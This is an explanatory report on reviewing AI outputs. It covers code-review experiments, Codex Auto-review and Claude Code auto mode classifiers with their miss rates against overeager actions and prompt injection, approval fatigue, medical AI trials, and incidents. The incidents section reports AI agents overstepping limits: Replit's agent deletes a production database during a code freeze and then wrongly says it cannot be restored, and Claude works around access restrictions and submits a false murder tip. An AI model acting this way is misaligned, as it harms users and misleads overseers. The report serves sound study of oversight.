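Zietsman argues that an AI reviewer without a specification checks whether code is internally consistent, not whether it does what the customer wanted. If the wholesaler's contract with Harlow Packaging sets a price of $12 a box and the agent's code uses $14, the code may still be consistent, so a reviewer that has never seen the contract has no reason to object.

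In Zietsman's first test, Claude reviewed five functions containing textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years. It found all five mistakes in every run without a specification, because it had learned the rules in training. This is an important limit on the argument, since a reviewer can also compare the work with its own general knowledge.

Zietsman then planted mistakes that break specialist rules and had four AI tools review each function five times. The table shows how many times out of five each tool found the mistake.

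| Mistake | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong boundary for the "gas day" | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Cause-of-injury code allowed as the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong check digit for ship numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Miscalculated electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Gemini found the fuel mistake every time, so a different model can help if it happens to have learned the rule. Claude gave the swapped values as the official ones in all five reviews. No combination of the four tools would have caught the mistake in the diagnosis rule, although the rule is in published coding guidelines. A reviewer is presumably even less likely to have learned a company's unpublished rules.

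Tests based on the correct rules caught every mistake, but Zietsman wrote each test knowing which mistake it had to catch. Ordinary tests would miss some. Each experiment used only five functions, so the results show that such blind spots exist but can't show how common they are. However, an accident in another experiment supports the argument. Zietsman found that comments in the code had stated the correct rules, which gave Claude a specification to check against. With neutral comments instead, Claude missed one of the five mistakes in every run and another in one run out of five.

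Song found less evidence that written specifications help reviewers. GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether or not it saw the original request, and the Gemini models scored slightly higher without it. But that request was only the prompt that produced the work, and many of the planted errors were factual mistakes or contradictions that a reviewer could find without it. A specification such as a contract price or a bank's file format could help more, because it contains information that the work doesn't.

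Some comparisons don't need a language model. Ordinary software can check whether an account number matches the approved supplier record, and a plausible explanation won't affect the result. The AI reviewer can then handle questions that need judgement, such as whether a supplier's email changes the terms of a contract.

### Rubber Duck and triggers based on the stage of work

Coding assistants often request a second opinion at particular stages of a task, whatever their confidence. GitHub's critic, called Rubber Duck, does this in the company's command-line coding tool. It is named after the programmers' habit of explaining a problem to a toy duck. GitHub lists four situations in which the assistant may call it automatically:

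- after drafting a plan
- after writing complex code
- after writing tests, but before running them
- when it is stuck in a loop or can't make progress

A user can also ask for a critique at any time. Since an update in May 2026, GitHub has used a Claude model to review sessions that run on GPT, and GPT-5.5 can review sessions that run on Claude. The critic can read the project's files but can't change them. It sorts its findings into blocking issues, non-blocking issues and suggestions, and has instructions to ignore style.

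Reviewing before the tests run makes sense because a coding agent can write tests that repeat the mistake in its code. If the wholesaler's agent puts the month first in dates when the bank's format doesn't, it may also write a test that checks for the month first, and the faulty code will pass.

GitHub tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as its critic on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult problems from real software projects. It reports that the pair closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. The size of the improvement depends on the size of that gap. On problems that involved at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, the gain over Sonnet alone was 3.8%, and on the hardest problems it was 4.8%.

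In one example, the critic found that a proposed scheduler would exit immediately after starting, without running any jobs. In another, it found that new code had stopped writing a value that three other files still needed. GitHub's comparison doesn't include Sonnet reviewed by a fresh session of Sonnet, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from using a different model.

According to GitHub, the assistant typically skips the critic for small, well-understood changes. This saves time, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its stakes. If the wholesaler's agent changes one digit of an account number in the payment code, it may skip the critic because the edit is small. The company would need a separate trigger for changes to account numbers.

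### Anthropic's advisor tool

With Anthropic's advisor tool, the model doing the work, called the executor, decides when to ask a second model for advice. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the executor requests advice but doesn't write a question. Anthropic's server then sends the whole conversation to the advisor, including tool results and the text written so far. The advisor, which can't use tools, returns a plan or a correction, and the executor continues.

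In Claude Code, the executor usually calls the advisor before settling on an approach, when an error keeps recurring, and before reporting that the work is done. But Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* describes the timing as "model-driven rather than rule-based". Users have no setting to force or limit the calls and can only ask for more or fewer in their instructions. Developers who build their own agents can limit the number of calls and, with some models, force one.

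The advisor lacks some of the kinds of independence Song lists. It sees all of the executor's work, including any mistaken assumptions. It can also be the same model, since Claude Code lets Opus advise Opus. But the advisor must be at least as capable as the executor, and that may matter more than independence.

Anthropic reports these gains from adding an advisor:

| Executor and advisor | Test | Result alone | Result with advisor |
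|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Coding problems in nine programming languages | Not stated | 2.7 points higher, at 11.9% lower cost |
| Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | Difficult web research | 19.7% | 41.2% |
| Sonnet 5, Fable 5 | SWE-Bench Pro, 482 tasks | About 75% | About 84% |

The older models' results come from Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), and SuperDataScience gives the newer result in absolute terms. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that the newer pair reached about 92% of Fable 5's own performance at 63% of the cost, with roughly one consultation per task.

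In the coding comparison, Sonnet alone could reason before answering, while Sonnet with the advisor had reasoning turned off and received a special prompt. Either difference could have affected the cost or the score, apart from any effect of the advisor. The large gain for Haiku shows that a weak model benefits from a much stronger one's advice, and Anthropic says that the benefit shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the advisor's. These results don't show what an equally capable second model would add.

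### Consulting too early or too often

Anthropic's tests also show that a badly timed consultation can make the work worse. Without special instructions, executors tend to ask too rarely on coding tasks. A reminder early in the task raised Haiku 4.5's task completion rate by about 7 percentage points. But on tasks where the executor would normally first ask at its seventh turn or later, the same kind of reminder at the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. Anthropic suggests that an early consultation may replace a later one that the executor would have made with more information.

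A stricter prompt tells the executor to consult the advisor before it first edits a file or runs a command that changes anything, even for a one-line edit. The stage of work therefore triggers the review, but only if the executor follows the instruction. A close variant of this prompt raised Haiku's success rate on a coding benchmark by about 7.5 points over the tool's default instructions, but lowered accuracy on a web-reading benchmark by about 4 points.

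For Opus, a similar prompt raised the success rate by 7 to 10 points on tasks where it had asked for advice too rarely. The prompt also made Opus ask for advice on tasks that needed no planning, and it had almost no overall effect on a mixed set of tasks. A company should therefore test a stage trigger separately for each model and each kind of work. The wholesaler might require a consultation before any change to the payment code but not before the agent looks up a delivery date.

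### False alarms and correct work made worse

In Song's experiment, a fresh Claude session reported an average of 4.5 problems per piece of work. Of these, 1.4 matched a planted error, and the study counted the other 3.1 as false alarms. Some of those may have been real errors that Claude had made without being told to.

The reviewers' severity labels were only a rough guide to which findings to check first. The outside models labeled 70% of their correct findings critical or major, but also 55% of their false alarms. About 9% of their false alarms seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and in most of these the reviewer reported that a real feature or tool didn't exist. A reviewer trained before a sales tax change could make the same kind of mistake by "correcting" an invoice that uses the new rate.

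Giving the reviewer a written specification doesn't prevent false alarms. Zietsman cites studies from 2025 and 2026 in which models often judged that correct code failed to meet its written requirements, and more elaborate prompts made this worse.

An engineer who needs ten minutes to dismiss each false alarm would spend about half an hour dismissing them for every piece of work in Song's test. With Rubber Duck, the generator itself acts on the findings, so a false alarm can lead it to break correct work.

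Suppose the wholesaler's coding agent fixes every real error that a fresh session finds, but also acts on one false alarm in ten and introduces an error each time. In a piece of work as flawed as Song's test material, the review removes 1.4 errors and adds 0.3. In work with no errors, it can only add them. If every piece drew the same number of false alarms, the review would reduce total errors only if at least 22% of the agent's work were as flawed as the test material and the rest had no errors.

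## Field trials and records from systems in use

People who review outputs at work have to stay attentive while nearly everything they check is fine, whereas reviewers in tests with planted errors usually have nothing else to do. The largest records of review at work come from coding agents, and medicine has trials that follow what happened to patients afterwards.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex must request approval before it does anything outside its sandbox, such as downloading a package. By default, it can read files, edit those in one folder and run local commands in the sandbox, but it can't use the network. With Auto-review on, its requests go to a second Codex agent instead of the user.

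According to OpenAI, this reviewer receives the proposed action and a shortened record of the session, including the user's messages, the first agent's visible updates and the results of its commands, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning. It considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effects, then approves or refuses the action and gives a reason. After a refusal, the first agent has to either find a safer way to continue or stop and ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. A user who disagrees can approve the action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

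Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the process with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Codex acted inside the sandbox, without review | 9,280 |
| The reviewer approved the action | 713 |
| The reviewer refused, and Codex continued by a safer route | 4 |
| The reviewer refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With Auto-review, the user answers three requests instead of the 720 that manual approval would have required. The ratio depends on the work and on how OpenAI's customers set up the sandbox.

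The counts measure interruptions, so they can't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. OpenAI estimated detection rates on test sets made up largely of artificial cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help sends data to the wrong place, weakens security or does something irreversible. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, it refused 99.3% of attempts to run the attacker's code, steal secrets or upload files. Including destructive deletions and tampering lowers that rate to 90.2%, although OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the additional misses weren't serious.

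On a third set, the reviewer scored 96.1%, but this test counted a success if the reviewer would have refused at least one action in a harmful sequence. A refusal near the end could come after some of the damage had been done.

If all seven refusals in the illustration were correct and the reviewer caught 90% of dangerous requests, it would have let about one through. That estimate excludes the 9,280 actions the reviewer did not check. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers got the reviewer to approve actions it should have refused, and they warn against relying on it to catch a model that deliberately hides its aims.

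Where the boundary sits therefore matters as much as how good the reviewer is. If too many harmless actions go to review, OpenAI advises customers to add narrow exceptions to the sandbox instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more. The company also uses a novelty trigger on its own computers. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (2026) describes a network policy that allows expected websites, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

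### Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, Claude Code applies fixed rules before its classifier judges an action. According to Anthropic's documentation, a company can forbid an action or require a person's approval for it, and the classifier can't override either rule. A built-in list lets the agent read and search files without a check. The agent can also edit files in the project folder without one, because the user can inspect and undo those edits. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier unless a narrow rule already allows them.

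Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes the classifier as a two-stage cascade. In the first stage, a model answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, the same model evaluates the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. Both stages use only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of commands, which may contain an attacker's instructions. Codex's reviewer receives both the explanations and the results, but in Anthropic's tests, adding them made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions.

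The table shows the error rates from March.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions, but it more than doubles the miss rate on real cases. It can't catch anything the first stage missed, because it reviews only what the first stage blocked. With 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample consists of actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

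The value of the second stage depends on the stakes. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage lets through about one more dangerous action per 10,000 actions and prevents about 810 false alarms. If that dangerous action costs $5,000, the second stage is worthwhile only if each false alarm costs more than about $6. A false alarm usually makes the agent retry once, so the strict first stage alone might suit the wholesaler's payment code better. But it would interrupt people more often. At its false alarm rate of 8.5%, the agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks, which brings back manual approval, after about 235 harmless actions.

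At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the classifier might allow a risky action if the user's intent was unclear or if it had too little information about the user's systems. The March article adds that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, it put the figure at 97% and concluded that many users were clicking without reading. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests.

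A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Codex's reviewing agent approved 99% of the requests it reviewed, and fatigue can't explain that rate. The rejected plans do suggest that people read some requests. But users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, while they have little reason to reject a command to run the tests. Neither figure shows how many dangerous commands people approved.

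The changes people made to their settings are stronger evidence that the prompts were a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve some shell commands automatically. Many of these rules cover any program in a common language such as Python, which in practice allows almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users had the same kind of Python rule.

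The cost rule counts the time that each false alarm wastes, but it doesn't account for the fact that enough false alarms can lead people to switch the trigger off, and then nobody reviews the dangerous actions.

### The trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study measured how often people catch a dangerous command. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier.

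The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic's published counts also show how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some looked less dangerous than others. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of 6. Having a tester check everything the classifier allowed would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person's errors can therefore correlate with a model's too.

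Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is a likely cause, but people who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach 50. Anthropic doesn't state whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session.

These percentages may not carry over to developers at work. The testers were unfamiliar with the test environment and had none of their own data at risk, so they had less reason to be careful. But a developer who has approved thousands of harmless commands may be even less attentive. Anthropic also paid for the study and sells the classifier. It gives no false-alarm rates for the trial, which matter because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. In March, however, the classifier blocked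 only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

The gap between 13.6% and 89% is wide enough that the classifier would probably still do better than people who have to approve every request. The trial didn't test people who see only a few selected requests, which is how most triggers are supposed to work.

### Flagged sessions and outside tests

Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions from real use in May and June 2026. All the sessions had already been flagged by its safety system and came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded the harm in each. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, the share was 2.4%.

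Unlike the trial, this comparison involves real projects, but it covers only flagged sessions, and that selection could produce the difference by itself. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, of which 24 contain serious harm. If the safety system flags all 24 in each mode, along with enough harmless sessions to make 1,000 flagged sessions in auto mode and 381 in manual mode, the shares would be 2.4% and 6.3%, even though the two modes are equally safe. Users also choose their mode, and those who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. To compare the modes properly, Anthropic would need the harm rate among all sessions, including those its system didn't flag.

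Two outside companies tested auto mode with deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

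That result is weak evidence for Anthropic's classifier, because only 0.09% of attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded even without permission checks. The Codex figures are more informative. With full access, 19% of attacks succeeded, compared with 5.8% under Auto-review, so the reviewed setting cut successful attacks by about 70%. That is well below the 99.3% detection rate in OpenAI's own test, but the two figures measure different things, since an attack that stays inside the sandbox never reaches the reviewer. Anthropic commissioned the comparison, which used a custom browser connection without either company's built-in browser safeguards, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

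### Human review of production changes

Despite these results, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, and some of its customers do. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed engineers at three companies that use auto mode for most of their work. When a session can change live systems, Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, Kai Zhou reads the comments Claude writes on colleagues' code before they go out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people.

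Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they show what careful users do but not how common or effective those practices are. Gusto's team found that the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of its sessions, but some of those blocks may have been false alarms.

The advice seems to conflict with the trial, in which people missed 86% of dangerous commands. One possible explanation is that Kunsman, unlike the testers, knows his company's systems, has chosen to check this particular session and is responsible for the outcome. But when he switches to manual approval, he replaces the classifier instead of adding to it. A company that wants both checks could keep auto mode on and have a person inspect the finished change before it goes live.

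### One radiologist or two for a mammogram

European guidelines for breast cancer screening recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, which finds more cancers but doubles much of the work. In the MASAI trial in Sweden, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues tested whether an AI risk score could be used to decide which mammograms need the second reader (*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, 2023).

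A program called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score, and for scores of 8 and above they also saw marks on suspicious areas. A computer randomly assigned women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading without AI. The table shows the results for the first 80,000 women.

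| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 39,996 | 40,024 |
| Cancers found | 244 | 203 |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found at least as many cancers. At 50 mammograms an hour, the reduction would have saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work.

The 2,875 mammograms that scored 10 made up 7% of the total but contained 208 of the 244 cancers found, or one cancer in every 14 mammograms. Among the 30,464 that scored 7 or lower, radiologists found six cancers. Lång and colleagues cite earlier research in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one for roughly every 2,300 extra readings. Cancer was about 12 times as common among mammograms that scored 10 as in the whole group, so if a second reader adds the same proportion of cancers at every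 score, giving those mammograms a second reading would find one more cancer for about every 190 extra readings.

These counts leave out any cancers that the radiologists missed, but MASAI, unlike the coding studies, followed women long enough to detect many of them. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading, across all 105,934 women in the trial. The true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher than with double reading. The trial's limit was 20% higher, so the result shows that the arrangement was acceptably safe but not that it prevented interval cancers.

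Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers found either at screening or between screenings (interval cancers), compared with 73.8% for double reading. This comparison may overstate AI's advantage. In the full trial, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI than without it (6.4 versus 5.0), but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers might have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. The European panel still considers a real benefit likely because most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes.

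The trial can't separate the effect of the trigger from that of the marks on the images. It also took place at one centre with mostly experienced radiologists, one type of scanner and one AI program. Detection rates were also higher with AI in Denmark and Germany, though without random assignment. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that Denmark's programme found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, up from 7.0, while the amount of reading fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

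A person still read every mammogram in MASAI and made the decision, which also avoids legal uncertainty about leaving it to the AI. The trial therefore supports reducing the number of human readers from two to one for low-risk cases, but not to zero. If the wholesaler copied the rule, one clerk would check all 400 invoices and a second would check the riskiest 29. That makes 429 checks, which is fewer than the 800 needed if two clerks checked every invoice, but far more than under a rule that lets most invoices through unread.

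### AI alerts in Kenyan clinics

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, the roles are reversed. A clinician examines the patient and decides on the treatment, and a model reviews the decision. The reviewer, AI Consult, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Whenever the clinician finishes a part of the medical record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the model checks it and returns a colour:

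- **Green:** the model has no concerns.
- **Yellow:** the model has advice that the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red:** the model sees a serious problem, and the clinician has to acknowledge the alert before continuing.

Earlier designs had shown how much the timing matters. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to request a review, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then ran the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the treatment and was reluctant to change it. Early prompts also produced too many red alerts about missing details in a patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those alerts.

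In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians access to the AI tool. For the other half, the tool ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. Independent physicians then rated the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which group each note came from.

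| | First month | Following seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in diagnostic errors | 6% (could be chance) | 16% |
| Reduction in treatment errors | 4% (could be chance) | 13% |

At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Clinicians with the tool missed many of these warnings or saw them and changed nothing. Penda then appointed colleagues as coaches, tracked how often each clinician left a red alert unresolved, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% among those with the tool and stayed around 40% in the other group. Penda had also made the alerts faster and improved the prompts during the first month, so coaching may not explain the whole drop.

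Clinicians also began to avoid the mistakes that set off alerts. In the group with the tool, the share of visits with a red first rating from the model on at least one part of the record fell from 45% to 35%.

The reviewer's alerts did not reliably separate visits with treatment errors from those without. The physicians found such errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert, but also in 34% of those that ended green. Many of these errors were debatable, since two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed. The physicians saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so part of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care.

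Visits took a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. The tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits, so preventing each error took roughly 48 minutes of extra clinician time, though the tool also prevented other errors in that time. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

A second trial measured how well patients recovered. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without the tool and followed 9,347 of their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, an unplanned transfer to higher-level care and harm from a missed diagnosis. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and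 clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the true effect could plausibly range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures but not a small improvement. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. But a panel of Kenyan physicians judged the diagnoses and treatment plans better with the tool. The model cost about 4 cents per patient, and this time the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

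The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 28% of cases. This trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may help explain why patient outcomes barely differed.

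Following every alert would also carry risks. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), an audit of 1,469 records from the earlier version, found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. If they had been unable to overrule the system, patients would have been treated according to some of those harmful recommendations.

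### How the number of alerts affects attention

Codex and MASAI each sent about 7% of cases for an extra check. The Codex reviewer refused about one request in 100, while radiologists found a cancer in one of every 14 mammograms that scored 10. People have more reason to take alerts seriously when a fair share of them are right. A model is a better first reviewer for commands because it can check the 99 harmless requests without losing concentration.

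But human reviewers can catch rare errors. Under ordinary double reading in MASAI, roughly one woman in 150 had a cancer that was found at screening or emerged later, and the radiologists caught 74% of these cancers. Anthropic's testers caught 14% of the dangerous commands. Two trained radiologists read each mammogram, with time set aside for reading and a clear idea of what they were looking for, while the testers had to respond to prompts that interrupted another job.

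Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor results, because they missed 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Cutting 720 requests to three may keep reviewers from tiring, but to recognise a dangerous command they also have to know the system and understand why the request needs attention.

The clinics had far more alerts, with a red one in more than a third of visits, yet clinicians acted on more of them once Penda began measuring their responses. The wholesaler could likewise track how often its clerk pays an invoice without resolving its warning, and review some of those cases with the clerk each week. It could also set aside time for the clerk to check flagged invoices, with the purchase order and supplier record already open, instead of interrupting the clerk's other work for each one.

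## Incidents and random audits as evidence of missed errors

An organisation's review records contain few of the errors that a trigger or a reviewer missed. Incidents reveal some of them and show how much harm a single missed error can do. To learn how common such errors are, the organisation has to check a random sample of the outputs it has used.

### A wrong price at a lending platform

In February 2026 an error in one price formula cost Moonwell, a blockchain lending platform, $1.78 million. Borrowers put up digital assets as collateral and lose them if their value falls too low. One of these assets, cbETH, was worth about 1.12 units of the cryptocurrency ether, or roughly $2,200. The new formula left out the conversion from ether to dollars and reported a price of $1.12. Borrowers lost 1,096 cbETH, and Moonwell was left with loans that the remaining collateral didn't cover.

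According to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, a Moonwell contributor submitted the code with Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. A rule requiring independent review of high-stakes changes, including any change to pricing code, would have applied. The code arrived as a pull request, which another programmer normally reviews, but Protos doesn't report who reviewed this one or how. Mikko Ohtamaa of the company Trading Strategy said that automated tests catch this kind of error whoever writes the code, and that Moonwell's tests didn't check whether the price was plausible.

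Moonwell's monitoring detected the wrong price, and the platform restricted new loans. But correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days. Nobody could bypass them, and borrowers kept losing collateral. A compulsory review can therefore prolong an error as well as prevent one. An organisation that requires approval for changes also needs a way to halt a faulty process without waiting for approval.

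The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) classifies the loss as an AI incident. The loss isn't evidence that AI writes worse pricing code than people do, since two other pricing failures in late 2025 cost Moonwell $5.4 million, and Protos attributes neither to AI.

### Invented citations that passed a review

In April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to apologise for an emergency motion it had filed in the New York bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. Hoodline (2026) reports that the motion cited fabricated authorities and misquoted others, that the firm's staff had ignored its AI policies, and that a second-level review had missed the errors. The opposing law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found them, according to Carrier Management (2026).

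Any rule that requires review of court filings would have covered this motion, and Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* confirms that it went through the firm's standard review. The reviewer still missed the errors, possibly because a lawyer who reads a motion for its argument can find it persuasive without looking up the cases. Looking up every citation in a legal database would expose an invented case, and it takes little judgement. The firm had to file a corrected motion and apologise to the judge and its opponents, and the damage to its reputation is harder to measure.

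The Australian government hired Deloitte Australia to examine the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte's report, which the government published in July 2025, contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to academic papers that don't exist. Newsday (2025) describes the errors as apparently AI-generated. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, drew attention to them. In its apology, Deloitte (2025) told the department that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", so its reviewers never had a proper chance to find the errors.

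Deloitte refunded over A$97,000, or 22%, of a contract worth about A$440,000, CFO Dive reports. The department said the substance of the report still stood. High stakes would have triggered a review here too, since officials could rely on the report when deciding how to treat people on welfare. But Deloitte already had a review process, so a new rule requiring one would have added little. It needed a way to stop staff from delivering a report before its review was complete, while Sullivan & Cromwell needed a review that could detect invented cases.

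### A deleted production database

In July 2025 an AI agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the system was under a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, and that the agent was told not to proceed without human approval. According to SFist (2025), it was also told to show all proposed changes before making them.

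Lemkin could reasonably assume he would see a deletion before it happened. But the requirement existed only as text, which the agent could disregard because no software enforced it. A stakes trigger built into the database's permissions would have held the command regardless of what the agent decided. Replit later began automatically separating test databases from live ones, which removes the need for that trigger during development.

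The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway and recovered it, so he mostly lost time, and Replit offered a refund. If he had believed the agent, the data could have been lost permanently. After an incident, the agent's account of the damage is another output that needs independent review. Many details of this case come from Lemkin's posts and the agent's replies, although Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion.

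### Restricted data and an unfamiliar website

Privacy errors are hard to document because the people affected may never learn that someone has seen their data. Publishing the details can also expose a weakness that others could exploit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) withholds the names of the organisations involved for this reason and at their request. Among other incidents, it describes Claude working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token.

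The data may not have been personal, so this case only resembles a privacy breach. A wholesaler's agent that bypassed the access controls on payroll files would be doing the same thing with worse consequences. A useful trigger would escalate any attempt to reach data by another route after a system has refused access. A confidence trigger might not fire, since the agent can be quite sure that it has found the right data. Anthropic identified its cases after Claude had acted, so no reviewer had stopped the model in time. The company judges that the real-world impact was minimal.

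Another of Anthropic's cases took place on a police website. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one of those pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Claude filled in the form to say that it might have information about a killing. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the Philadelphia police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, a date given by CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

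A novelty trigger would have flagged this page, since a murder tip line is unlike most websites an agent visits. But it would also have flagged almost every other randomly selected page, so a reviewer would have had to look at hundreds of harmless pages to reach this one. A stakes trigger on submitting forms to outside organisations would have been more selective. The spam label limited the harm, and no check on Anthropic's side stopped the form from being submitted. If someone had forwarded the tip, detectives might have spent time on it. The police did not hear of it for 81 days, which also shows how long an error can go unnoticed when it causes no visible damage.

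### Hindsight

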